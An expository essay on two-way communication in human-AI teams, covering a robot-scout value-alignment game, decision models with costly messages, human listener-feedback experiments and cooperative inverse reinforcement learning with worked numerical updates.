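# Two-way communication between humans and AI teammates: listening, speaking and team performance

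## The claim that AI teammates must both listen and speak

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and at least one AI system, either a program or a robot, who work on a common task and whose actions depend on each other. For example, a commander might direct three robot scouts across ground that she cannot see. The scouts can observe the ground near them, defuse bombs and pick up gold, but only the commander knows the mission's purpose and whether it matters more to arrive quickly or to search thoroughly. If she does not tell the scouts, they may spend an hour collecting gold that the mission does not require. She will not notice the misunderstanding during that hour if the scouts do not tell her their plans.

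In *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) built a game around two-way communication between humans and robots. They open the paper with a general claim: "A prerequisite for social coordination is bidirectional communication between teammates." They describe each teammate as both a receptive listener and an expressive speaker. A robot that fails at either could undermine the group's performance because its values and the human's diverge.

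The claim that AI teammates must both listen and speak combines three claims. The first is that communication is a prerequisite of coordination, so a team that exchanges nothing cannot coordinate. A single team that works smoothly in silence would refute this. The second is that communication must run both ways, so orders alone or reports alone are not enough. A team that needs orders but no reports would refute this claim but not the first. The third is that failure in either role harms the group. This is the easiest to test, since an experimenter can take one role away and see whether the score falls. Yuan and colleagues hedge this third claim ("could undermine") and did not test it in this way. They measured how well robots and people estimated each other's priorities, and left the effect on task performance to future work. They also write that human collaborators share information in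 both directions "in most cases", which is weaker than calling it a prerequisite.

### The basic terms

Values here are the weights that a person or a machine gives to the goals of a task. The game has four goals (saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources), and their weights are percentages that add up to 100. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two goals, and that the commander puts 60% on time and 40% on resources. A direct route that earns 9 points for time and 3 for resources is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6 to her. A roundabout route that earns 4 and 9 is worth 6.0, so she prefers the direct one. If the weights were swapped, the direct route would be worth 5.4 and the roundabout one 7.0. Scouts who knew the ground perfectly would therefore still choose the wrong route if they had her weights backwards. The machine's current guess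 at those weights is called its value estimate, and the scouts in the game begin with 25% for each goal.

Listening means inferring a teammate's values, intentions or knowledge from their words, feedback or actions, and acting on the result. If the commander accepts a route towards a half-explored ring of bombs, a listening scout raises its estimate of how much she cares about bombs and plans its next move accordingly. Speaking means giving a teammate information about one's own beliefs, intentions or reasons. A scout might say that it wants to save time at the cost of exploring the map, from which the commander can infer what it thinks her priorities are. Offering such information before anyone asks is called pushing, and asking for it is called pulling.

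Listening and speaking do not require words. An explicit message, such as a sentence or the press of a button, only informs, while a movement can also do part of the work. Yuan and colleagues give an example from research on apes. Many chimpanzees come to use a stylised raised arm to show that they are about to hit another chimpanzee and so begin a bout of play. The movement became a signal only as the animals repeated the exchange. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, cite evidence that people and robots hand objects to each other more slowly when the robot gives no sign of what it is about to do.

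Common ground is what teammates all know and know that they all know. The psychologist Herbert Clark made the term standard in the study of conversation. If a scout reports a blocked path and the commander reads the report without acknowledging it, both have the information, but it is not common ground because the scout cannot be sure she has it. A shared mental model is broader and consists of team members' compatible understandings of the task, the goals and one another. Lyons and colleagues also include the equipment, each member's strengths and weaknesses, and who does what. A pilot and a navigator can share such a model without knowing the same things. Lyons and colleagues point out that if everyone on a team knew everything, the team would have little need for several members.

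Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use these to predict their actions. A scout uses theory of mind when it expects the commander to refuse a detour because she, unlike the scout, still believes the road ahead is clear.

### Four arrangements of the channels

Communication between one person and one machine can be open or closed in each direction, which gives four arrangements. Neither side communicates when a robot mower starts at ten every morning and mows whatever is there, so the gardener moves her hose before ten. In a lift, only the human speaks. She presses a button and the lift takes her up without explanation, and Lyons and colleagues compare a pilot's dealings with an autopilot to this. With a lane-departure warning, only the machine speaks. It beeps when the car drifts, and the driver can't tell it that she moved over on purpose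 to pass a cyclist. Both directions are open when a navigation app offers a detour that saves eight minutes but costs a toll, the driver declines, and the app stops proposing toll roads.

Some machines, such as lifts, don't need to hold a discussion with their users, so the case for two-way communication depends on the task. It applies to the commander's task because she and the scouts each have information that the other side needs.

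Yuan and colleagues criticize earlier research for mostly supporting communication in one direction at a time. Explainable AI, which tries to make a model's decisions understandable to people, covered communication from the AI to the human. Some of its systems let a user probe the model, and others correct the user's mistaken beliefs about what the robot is doing. In both cases, the user's replies may change the system's explanations but rarely its decisions.

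Inverse reinforcement learning lets a machine listen by inferring the goals that would explain an expert's recorded behaviour. The machine learns from the expert, but the expert doesn't find out what it has inferred. These methods also need a great deal of recorded behaviour, which is expensive to collect in medicine or the military, and they do not suit a mission that is already under way. Yuan and colleagues instead want an exchange in which the machine's decisions and the person's understanding both change as the work proceeds.

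The complaint seems a fair account of usual practice in 2022. Lyons and colleagues had made much the same criticism of inverse reinforcement learning a year earlier, though they knew of an exception, an algorithm that inferred a person's changing preferences in real time. One of their criticisms, that most such methods assume a person's preferences stay the same, also applies to the scouts' game.

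### Whose values are unknown, and whose change

Human and machine values can be "not aligned" in two ways. When values are unknown, the machine is meant to serve the human's weights but lacks information about them. The scouts are in this position, because the experimenters gave the weights only to the commander and the scouts have no aims of their own. When values conflict, the machine acts on weights that differ from the human's, even if it has accurate information about hers. For example, a scout programmed by its manufacturer to put 50% on keeping itself undamaged would still take the long way round the minefield, even if the commander explained the mission perfectly and the scout modelled her perfectly. Better communication can solve the first problem, but there is no reason to expect it to solve the second by itself. Yuan and colleagues' results all concern unknown values.

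Their phrase "bidirectional value alignment" could mislead, because both sides learn but the human's values don't change. They track three quantities: the user's true values, the robots' estimate of those values, and the user's belief about the robots' current estimate. Alignment means that the robots' estimate gets closer to the true values, and the user's belief gets closer to the robots' actual estimate. For example, if the commander gives time a weight of 60%, the scouts estimate 50%, and she thinks they estimate 30%, then successful alignment moves the scouts' estimate towards 60% and her belief about it follows.

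*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same words for a broader idea. Its framework, based on 411 papers published between 2019 and January 2024, has two halves: fitting AI to humans, and helping humans adjust to AI in how they think and behave. The second half includes teaching people how AI works, helping them trust it no more than it deserves, and studying how it changes their habits. In one example, working with AI assistance changed how writers saw their writing and how they wrote, which created new demands on the next generation of assistants. The framework's definition of values covers moral principles such as fairness and honesty as well as the weights people give to the goals of a task. Shen and colleagues expect people's values to shift as they live with AI.

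In the game, the commander's weights are fixed, so anyone can score the scouts against them. If the scouts could influence her weights, closer agreement might mean either that they had learned what she wanted or that she had given way to them. The claim that AI teammates must both listen and speak concerns the narrower setting, where the weights are fixed.

### Tool or teammate

Some researchers reject the word "teammate". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that only humans are legally and morally liable, and that computers' strengths, such as huge databases and superhuman sensors, are not those of a colleague. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book, he prefers the term "tele-bots", meaning devices under human control, and doubts that designers can deliver the perfect buddy or sidekick that "teammate" implies. A related objection is that robots have neither humanlike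 mental models nor a sense of self, so people will find them untrustworthy and exclude them from their teams.

The claim holds even if one drops the word "teammate". It requires only that the commander and the scouts depend on each other. She cannot finish the mission without them, and they cannot choose a route well without what she knows. The scouts need no self or legal liability for this, and she may still regard them as equipment. Shneiderman's own alternative also requires two-way communication. His article *Human-Centered AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, asks for devices that give users high levels of understanding and control. To do that, a device must show users what they need to understand and take in what they want it to do.

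Shneiderman mainly objects to software that infers what its users want. The same article describes his 1997 debates with Pattie Maes of MIT, who wanted software agents that take the initiative because they know their users' interests. The scouts are agents of this kind, because they infer weights that the commander never enters.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that interdependence is what makes people treat a machine as a teammate. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, had 56 students rank 12 items by their usefulness for survival in a desert, discuss the items with a computer, and then rank them again. They told some students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and others that only their own work would count. Separately, they told some students that they and the computer were the "blue team", but this label made no detectable difference.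 Students who believed they would share the computer's evaluation felt more like part of a team, thought its information was better, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's.

Both camps should be cautious about that last result. The experimenters had generated the computer's ranking mechanically from each student's own, for example by moving an item from second place to fifth, so it reflected no knowledge of deserts. A sentence about shared evaluation was enough to make people defer more to a formula, which is close to what Shneiderman fears from the teammate metaphor. The study measured attitudes and conformity, and it offers no evidence that the pairs did better work.

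Lyons and colleagues argue that interdependence is not enough to make a team. Their definition also requires a machine with some authority to act, signals of intent, shared mental models and rich communication. They give the example of a pilot who readily relies on an autopilot but would balk at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, quote a definition from an earlier review that also includes "mutual communication" and a sharing of intents. These requirements may describe good teams well, but they make the claim of Yuan and colleagues true by definition, because a group without two-way communication would not count as a team. The claim can be tested only if the definition of a team requires just interdependence and a common task.

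### What researchers study under the name

Hughes and Habli searched three databases for experiments on human-AI teams published up to April 2025. They included 53 papers reporting 54 studies, 34 of which paired one person with one AI system. They sorted the studies by how team members depend on each other, whether roles are interchangeable, who leads and how information flows. Five of the resulting team types had at least three studies each.

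| Type of team | Studies | How the members work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | The AI recommends, then one person decides | Naming dog breeds in pictures |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles work as a unit | An AI navigator with a human pilot and photographer |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person and one AI go back and forth, and typically neither can do everything alone | A cooking game in which each controls different steps |
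| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI share the same role | Passing the ball in a car-football game |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members share the same role | People and an AI agreeing on quiz answers |

The AI-assistant studies are the largest group but bear least on the claim. In a typical one, the AI gives its recommendation and the person's decision ends the exchange, so the AI speaks but has no opportunity to listen. Hughes and Habli find it hard to say why such a system is more than a tool. They calculate that 25 of the 54 studies (46%) would be excluded if a team required an AI with a distinct role that people see as a teammate. The scouts' situation, in which each side has something the other lacks, most resembles the forced-dependency type, which has six studies.

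Hughes and Habli included only papers with "human-AI team" or a close variant in the title or keywords, which leaves out much work on human-robot and human-autonomy teams, and one author did all the coding. They looked for negotiation, in which parties in conflict try to reach agreement, and found none. None of the 54 studies had humans and AI intentionally hold opposing views.

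## When a team needs messages, and in which direction

A message can improve a team's result only if one member knows something that another does not, and knowing it would change what the other does, now or later. The improvement must also be large enough to justify the time and attention the message takes. Suppose a scout finds that the bridge on the commander's route has collapsed. Telling her is worthwhile because she does not know and will choose another road. The report would not help if she could see the bridge herself, or if it were on a road she never meant to take.

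This private-information condition also determines the direction of messages, which must go from the member who has the information to the member whose action depends on it. With a lift, messages from the passenger are enough, because the lift has no information that would change which button she presses. Two-way communication can help only when each side has information relevant to the other's choices.

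Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, built a version of this condition into a planner for a robot that shares a task with a person. In one of their examples, cooking pasta, the robot salts the water. If the person is in the kitchen, she knows about it. If she is in another room, she still believes the water is unsalted and might salt it again. The planner estimates what she believes, updates the estimate according to what she could have observed, and adds a message only where the difference between her belief and the facts would affect the task. They warn that a robot can disturb the work by saying too much as well as too little. They also assume that the robot's picture of the world is always correct, so the person has no facts to report. She still makes choices that the robot can't dictate, but the robot does nearly all the explaining.

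### Coordination without messages

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they could not get in touch beforehand. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon works because each person expects the other to find it obvious, even though it is otherwise no better than eleven o'clock. Economists call such an answer a focal point. It depends on shared background, so a visitor who has never heard of Grand Central has no reason to wait there.

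Conventions are a more reliable way to coordinate without messages. Drivers who keep to the right avoid one another all day without discussing it. Somebody had to announce many conventions at some point, so communication did come first in those cases, but that concerns a team's history rather than how it works now.

*Cooperation Without Communication* (Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein, 1986) analysed how computer agents interact when they cannot exchange messages, and how different assumptions about their rationality affect what they achieve. In the simplest case, one agent has a choice that is better whatever the other does. If the northern road is better for one scout whatever a second scout does, the first will take it, and the second can predict this and plan around it. The paper also extended rationality from single actions to whole decision procedures. Two agents that know they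 run the same procedure on the same problem can each expect the other to reach the same conclusion. This kind of reasoning requires each agent to know how much the other values each outcome, and the scouts do not know this about their commander.

In a harder version of the problem, the agents don't necessarily know how their partners think. In 2010 Peter Stone and colleagues named this ad hoc teamwork. An agent must work well with teammates it has never met, without agreeing on a strategy first. A newcomer to a casual football match does this when she sees that nobody is defending and drops back. She may be free to shout to her teammates, but even without a prior agreement she can do a good deal by watching.

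Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, tested machines in this position with real people. They used Overcooked-AI, a simplified cooking game in which players move ingredients around a kitchen for a shared score. Ten people each played with one machine at a time, and another twenty did so in pairs. Each person or pair tried three machine partners on three kitchen layouts. The experimenters banned talking and told the players nothing about how the machines chose their actions.

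The new machine in the study compares the recent course of play (each player's position, direction, held items and actions) with the play of teams it met in training. In training, it earned extra reward for moving a game towards the habits of the better teams. On a layout where ingredients had to pass along a chain before reaching a pot, people who played alone with this machine scored 251.4 on average, against 217.0 and 173.7 with its two rivals. On another layout, pairs of people scored 479.1 with it, against 435.1 and 423.0 with the rivals. Sheng and Paleja report twelve planned comparisons, of which only these four showed significant differences.

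The teams coordinated without words, and the quality of the machine affected how well they did it. No group was allowed to talk, so it is unknown whether talking would have helped. The game also made silent coordination easier. Everyone knew that the goal was the score, so nobody had private priorities to explain, and the game waited for every player to act before it moved on. The experimenters did not control nonverbal cues, so two people on the same team could have glanced at each other or pointed.

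Whether such a study refutes the claim that communication is a "prerequisite" depends on what counts as communication. If only messages count, the silent kitchens and Schelling's strangers are both counterexamples. If anything a teammate can infer from a visible movement also counts, the cooks were communicating all the time. It is then hard to describe a team that would refute the claim, although Schelling's strangers still do, because they can't see each other until they meet. The claim still holds in a narrower form, that a team needs messages when its members hold private information that matters to one another and that they can't get from observation, convention or guesswork.

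### A decision model with costly messages

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, which first appeared in 2002, express this conditional claim mathematically. They start from the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of a team whose members each see part of the world, and add messages that carry a penalty. Claudia Goldman and Shlomo Zilberstein developed a closely related model in the same period.

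The world is in some state s, such as the positions of the bombs and the gold. At each step, agent i receives an observation, which may be partial or wrong. Its belief state b_i is the record of everything it has observed and heard so far. It then chooses a message σ_i by a rule called its communication policy, π_iΣ, which assigns a message to every belief state. After receiving its teammates' messages it updates b_i and chooses an action a_i by a second rule, π_iA. The actions move the world to a new state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), and the whole team receives one reward:

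R(s, a, σ) = R_A(s, a) + R_Σ(s, σ), where R_Σ(s, σ) ≤ 0.

Here a and σ stand for the actions and messages of all the agents together. The first term is what the team earns from its actions, and the second is the cost of its messages. Since the second term is never positive, a message earns nothing by itself. It can pay only by changing a teammate's beliefs and, through them, a later action. The value of a pair of policies is the expected sum of rewards up to a final step T:

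V = E[R⁰ + R¹ + … + Rᵀ].

A communication policy is worth having if the best V with it exceeds the best V in silence.

When sending messages carries no penalty (R_Σ = 0), no policy beats having every agent report all its observations to the whole team. A team that does this can work out what messages it would have received under any other policy, even one that involves silence or lying, and act as if it had heard only those, so it can always do at least as well. Messages make no difference if every agent can see the full state for itself or if no agent sees anything, because in both cases the agents have nothing new to tell each other.

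Messages also affect how hard it is to find a good plan. If agents can send messages without penalty, planning for the team is no harder than planning for a single agent that has everybody's sensors. If messages are penalized or impossible, the problem is NEXP-complete rather than PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists think is much harder, because each agent must plan for everything its teammates might have seen without telling it.

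The model can represent the commander's values if we treat her weights as a feature of the world that only she observes. The rewards then depend on something the scouts can't observe, so her messages can be worth sending. This works only for unknown values, because Pynadath and Tambe define a team as agents who share one reward and have no private goals. The model therefore doesn't cover a scout with its own interest in staying undamaged.

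Some of their other assumptions suit machines better than people. One is that messages arrive instantly and without error, and another is that agents remember everything they have heard. For a commander who receives every sensor reading from three scouts, setting aside the ones she doesn't need takes effort, so the advice to tell everything does not apply to her. A third assumption is that all members know the model and know that the others know it. A person who has just met a robot may not know what it will do if she says nothing.

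### A worked example with two routes

The following numbers are invented, to show how the costs of messages decide which channels are worth opening. A robot must choose between two routes. Route A scores 8 on time and 2 on resources, and route B scores 3 and 9. The human's weights for time and resources are either (0.8, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.8), and the robot considers the two equally likely. Only the human knows which is right. Multiplying the scores by the weights gives the worth of each route to her:

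| | Weights (0.8, 0.2) | Weights (0.2, 0.8) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 6.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Route B | 4.2 | 7.8 | 6.0 |

Without further information, the robot takes route B, which has the better average. The human does not know this default and thinks the robot is equally likely to take either route. A message from her lowers the team's payoff by 1, because she has to stop what she is doing, while an announcement by the robot lowers it by 0.2. The robot infers nothing from her silence unless it has announced a plan.

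In silence, the robot takes B and the expected payoff is 6.0.

Now the robot can listen but not speak. If the human prefers A, she expects 5.5 from silence, the average of 6.8 and 4.2. A message ensures A and brings 6.8 − 1 = 5.8, so she sends it. If she prefers B, she expects 5.5 from silence, the average of 3.2 and 7.8. A message brings 7.8 − 1 = 6.8, so she sends one in this case too. The team's expected payoff is (5.8 + 6.8) / 2 = 6.3. Half of the time, she gives up 1 to ask for the route that the robot was going to take anyway.

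A robot that speaks without listening announces B and then takes it. The human can't act on this message, so the payoff is 6.0 − 0.2 = 5.8, which is worse than silence. The announcement would be more useful in a task where she also had a choice to make, such as where to wait for the robot.

With both channels open, the robot announces B and the human replies only if she objects. If she prefers A, the team gets 6.8 − 0.2 − 1 = 5.6 if she corrects the robot and 4.2 − 0.2 = 4.0 if she says nothing, so she corrects it. If she prefers B, she says nothing and the team gets 7.8 − 0.2 = 7.6. The expected payoff is (5.6 + 7.6) / 2 = 6.6, the highest of the four.

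Speaking makes listening cheaper because it turns the human's silence into an answer. Her messages now cost 0.5 on average instead of 1, and the robot learns her weights just as surely. It spends 0.2 to save 0.5. In general, if her message costs h and the announcement costs r, a listening robot that hears from her every time earns 7.3 − h, while one that also announces its plan earns 7.3 − h/2 − r. The announcement pays when r is less than half of h. Other costs give other winners:

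| Human message | Robot announcement | Silence | Robot only listens | Robot only speaks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5.8 | **6.6** |
| 1 | 0.6 | 6.0 | **6.3** | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 | **7.1** | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 5.25 | 5.8 | **6.35** |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | **6.0** | **6.0** | 5.8 | 5.9 |

The fourth row shows that allowing messages can hurt the team. When a message costs 1.5, a human who prefers A no longer sends one (6.8 − 1.5 = 5.3, less than the 5.5 she expects from silence), but one who prefers B still does (7.8 − 1.5 = 6.3). The robot therefore hears only from the person whose message changes nothing, and the team does worse than if nobody could speak. In the last row, messages cost so much that nobody contacts a robot that only listens, and an announcement from the robot prompts corrections that cost almost as much as they gain.

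A convention would beat all four arrangements at the original costs. If the human already knew that the robot takes B unless told otherwise, she would speak only when she wanted A, and the team would earn (5.8 + 7.8) / 2 = 6.8 without any announcement. Pynadath and Tambe assume this situation, since everyone in their teams knows the model. The announcement in the example is worth 0.2 only because the human does not know the robot's habits, which suggests that a robot should explain its plans more to a new partner than to an old one. The real costs of messages vary with the task, and researchers have measured them in some human-AI teams.

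### Experiments that removed the reply

In an experiment published in 1951, Harold Leavitt and Ronald Mueller tested the effect of listener feedback by having a speaker describe geometric figures to people who tried to draw them. In some trials the listeners could not respond at all, and in others they could ask whatever they liked. When listeners could ask questions, their drawings were more accurate and both sides were more confident, but the descriptions took longer. A later classroom version, *One-Way, Two-Way*, is designed to show students the "superior functioning of two-way communication", so it illustrates the finding rather than testing it again.

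Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, ran a more detailed experiment with 76 students working in pairs. One student, the director, had a finished model of six to eight large Lego blocks. The other, the builder, had loose blocks and had to make an identical model without seeing the original. Each pair built ten models. In 14 pairs the director could see the builder's hands and blocks, and in another 14 a low barrier hid them. All 28 of these pairs could talk freely. In the other ten pairs the director recorded the instructions, and the builder worked from the tape later.

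| | Talk, blocks visible | Talk, blocks hidden | Recorded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Models with an error | 4% | 5% | 39% |
| Time per model | 90 s | 194 s | 274 s to record, 245 s to build |

Spoken replies alone kept errors down to 5% when the director could not see the blocks, but the pairs took twice as long as when the blocks were visible and used 450 words per model instead of 213. Much of the extra effort went into checking. On one model that Clark and Krych timed closely, checking took 21% of the time with the blocks hidden and 5% with them visible. If the director can see the blocks, the builder can put one down, and the director sees that it is right and goes on. Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference.

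The recorded instructions failed even though the builders could stop and rewind the tape, which they did an average of 7.7 times per model. The most accurate of these pairs did only as well as the least accurate of the pairs who could talk while the blocks were hidden. The first builder to use the worst set of recordings got all ten models wrong, and a second builder given the same recordings got nine wrong, so the errors came mostly from the instructions. The directors could study each model for as long as they wanted before speaking, but they still could not foresee where a listener would go wrong.

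One-way communication didn't save any work either. Recording and building took a total of 519 person-seconds per model. In Clark and Krych's comparison, pairs who could talk took 183 seconds, or 366 person-seconds. Leavitt and Mueller's listeners gained accuracy but took longer, whereas here the pairs who could talk were both faster and more accurate. One difference is that this comparison counts the time spent preparing and replaying the recordings.

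The recorded instructions would likely fail with a robot builder too, because the problem was the human's inadequate description. The Lego task also closely matches the commander's position, since one side knows the goal and the other handles the pieces.

Human-AI teams may not work as easily as the successful pairs did. Builders constantly helped their directors. Two-thirds of the hand actions that Clark and Krych coded were gestures made for the director to see, such as holding up a block or poising it over where it might go, and directors often changed a sentence halfway through in response. A robot arm that moves straight to its target gives the director no such chance to correct it unless its designers add one. Video may not replace working side by side either. *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (Gergle, 2004) reports that people working side by side consistently outperformed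 those using communication tools, but that results were mixed when the shared view came by video.

The Lego directors could also see a misplaced block as soon as it was down, whereas the commander can't see a wrong value estimate. If a scout walks towards a ridge where there is gold, it may be going for the gold or taking the quickest way across. The commander could watch every step and still not know which, so she depends more on being told than the directors did.

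## Listening: how a robot works out what a person values

The scouts don't know the commander's weights, so besides planning, they must infer the weights from her behaviour. She may behave differently once she realises that they are learning from it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a human and a robot.

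### A game in which only the human knows the reward

The world is in some state s, the human takes an action a_H, and the robot takes an action a_R. A function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) gives the reward for each step, where θ is what the human cares about, such as the commander's four weights. The human knows θ, but the robot knows only how probable each possible θ is. Both receive the same reward, so the robot scores well only by doing what the human wants. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the rules include neither. Because the two share one reward, the game, like Pynadath and Tambe's model, covers only unknown values.

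The robot learns what the human wants without coming to want the same things for itself. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should conclude that she would like some coffee.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as efficiently as she would alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting this way can be a poor way to teach a robot. In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

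Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to work this way concludes only that θ is below one half, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own output is worth 0.02 less, while the robot's is worth 4.1 more. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

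The same effect appeared in a simulation in which a simulated human steered a robot around a grid and then left it to continue alone. In an efficient demonstration, the robot went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so it learned little about the rest of the grid. In a demonstration designed to teach, it also visited the other good area. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots that saw the teaching demonstrations did better on every measure. Because the humans were simulated, the result shows what a good teacher would do rather than what people do.

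Finding the best pair of strategies in such a game takes a great deal of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the game to a planning problem for a single agent, in which the robot needs to remember only its current belief about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the complexity by a further exponential factor and allowed for humans who make mistakes. Exact solutions are still usually too slow to compute in the middle of a task, so practical systems use approximations.

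### Demonstrations beforehand and reactions during the task

A robot can learn what a person values from records before it starts work. *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability* (Gombolay, 2024) describes a method that inferred the individual priorities of the NASA planners who design paths for the Mars rover Curiosity. Learning from records suits dangerous work because the robot need not learn by trial and error.

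The scouts have no such records. In each round of the game that Yuan and colleagues built, each of the three scouts makes one proposal, which the commander accepts or rejects. The games lasted about 16 rounds on average, so the scouts received about 48 yes-or-no answers per game. To learn from so few answers, they need a detailed model of how the commander decides.

### Level 1: learning from a yes or a no

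The scouts first forecast where each candidate plan would leave the four goals at the end of the game, giving four numbers that Yuan and colleagues call the plan's features. They weight these numbers by their current estimate of the person's values and choose the plan with the highest total. Each scout then proposes its own part of that plan.

Yuan and colleagues decided against having the scouts propose whatever would teach them most, because the most informative proposals are usually the ones the scouts are least sure about, and a series of doubtful proposals could make them look unreliable. Proposing the current best plan also shows the commander what the scouts believe. If all three ignore the bombs, she can tell that they have underestimated how much she cares about bombs.

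The algorithm then needs a model of her answer. For proposal i, let Δ_i be the features of plans that include it minus the features of plans that leave it out. If θ is the list of weights, θ·Δ_i is the weighted benefit of including the proposal. The probability that she accepts is

p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₁ θ·Δ_i)).

The rationality parameter β₁ determines how closely her answers follow the benefit. At zero she accepts half of all proposals at random, and at very high values she accepts every proposal with a positive benefit and rejects every one with a negative benefit.

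After the answers arrive, the scouts adjust the weights so that those answers become more probable under the model. The direction of the adjustment is the gradient

g = β₁ Σ_i (m_i − p_i) Δ_i,

where m_i is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. This is the difference between the features she chose and the features the scouts expected her to choose on average. An answer that they were almost certain of barely changes the weights, while a surprising answer changes them a lot. The scouts add η·g to the weights, where η is the step size, and then project the result back onto the allowed weights, which must be positive and add up to 1.

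Suppose one scout proposes a detour to a ring of bombs. The detour takes 1 extra unit of time and gains 2 units of bomb investigation, so Δ = (−1, 2, 0, 0). With equal weights, the benefit is −0.25 + 0.50 = 0.25. If β₁ is 1, the probability of acceptance is 0.562. The commander accepts, so the gradient is (1 − 0.562) × Δ, or about (−0.438, 0.876, 0, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the weights change by a tenth of that. They now add up to 1.044, so the projection to the nearest allowed weights subtracts 0.011 from each.

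| | Time | Bombs | Exploration | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| After acceptance, before projection | 0.206 | 0.338 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| After acceptance and projection | **0.195** | **0.327** | **0.239** | **0.239** |
| If she had rejected it | 0.320 | 0.152 | 0.264 | 0.264 |

The scouts had estimated that a rejection was less likely than an acceptance, so a rejection would have changed the weights more. The proposal had nothing to do with exploration or resources, and the weights for those goals fell slightly after the acceptance only because all the weights must add up to 1.

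### Level 2: learning from the replies she did not send

At level 1, the commander judges each proposal on its merits. She may also know that the scouts are learning and choose her answers to teach them. Three proposals allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible replies, from accepting all of them to rejecting all of them. At level 2, the scouts assume that she tends to choose the reply whose level-1 update would bring them closest to her true weights, θ*. The probability of reply m is

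q(m) ∝ exp(−β₂ ‖θ + η g(m) − θ*‖²).

The double bars stand for distance, and β₂ determines how reliably she picks the best lesson.

The scouts can now look for the θ* that best explains why she chose this reply over the other seven. To find the direction in which to move, they differentiate the logarithm of q(m) with respect to θ*. The reply she sent contributes 2β₂(θ + η g(m) − θ*). The sum that makes the eight probabilities add up to 1 contributes the average of the same expression over all eight replies, with a minus sign. Since θ and θ* are the same in every reply, they cancel, which leaves 2β₂η(g(m) − E[g]), where E[g] is the average level-1 gradient over the eight replies, weighted by their probabilities. Multiplying by the step size and adding the level-1 update gives the full rule:

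θ ← θ + η g(m) + 2β₂η² (g(m) − E[g]).

The replies she did not send affect the extra term through E[g]. If the scouts would have learned the same thing from all eight replies, the term is zero and they learn nothing more from her choice. The term is larger when what they learn from her reply differs from what they would have learned from the others. Calculating the probabilities requires θ*, which the scouts do not know, so they use their estimate after the level-1 update instead.

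In the example with one proposal, a β₂ of 5 makes the extra step exactly as long as the level-1 step, and the weights become about (0.141, 0.403, 0.228, 0.228). A single proposal allows only two replies, so at level 2 the scouts just move the weights further in the same direction. With three proposals, level 2 can also change the direction, because it gives the individual answers different importance than level 1 does.

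People make similar inferences in conversation. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, someone says she likes warm coffee, and listeners conclude that she does not like it hot, because otherwise she would have said "hot". Linguists call this implied meaning pragmatic, as opposed to literal, and robots that reason this way make pragmatic inferences.

The extra term comes from an earlier paper, *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). In its method, a teacher picks one example at a time from a small batch, and the learner compares it with the examples the teacher passed over. With a computer as the teacher, this learner improved faster than one that used only the chosen examples, even when it saw just one of the rejected ones. It also learned well from a hostile teacher that always picked the least useful example, as long as it knew the teacher was hostile. An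 ordinary learner barely improved with that teacher. A learner that knows how the teacher chooses can therefore learn from the unchosen options even when the teacher isn't helpful.

In the scouts' game, the scouts ranked at least 60% of the goals correctly by a quarter of the way through. Every group of participants played with the same two-level algorithm, so the experiment did not measure how much level 2 contributed to this result.

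### When one action fits two goals

A literal robot can get stuck when the same action makes sense under two goals. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) illustrates this with ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen. The human wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. She then waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup and the two finish the meal. A literal robot sees the same actions and still thinks she wants salad.

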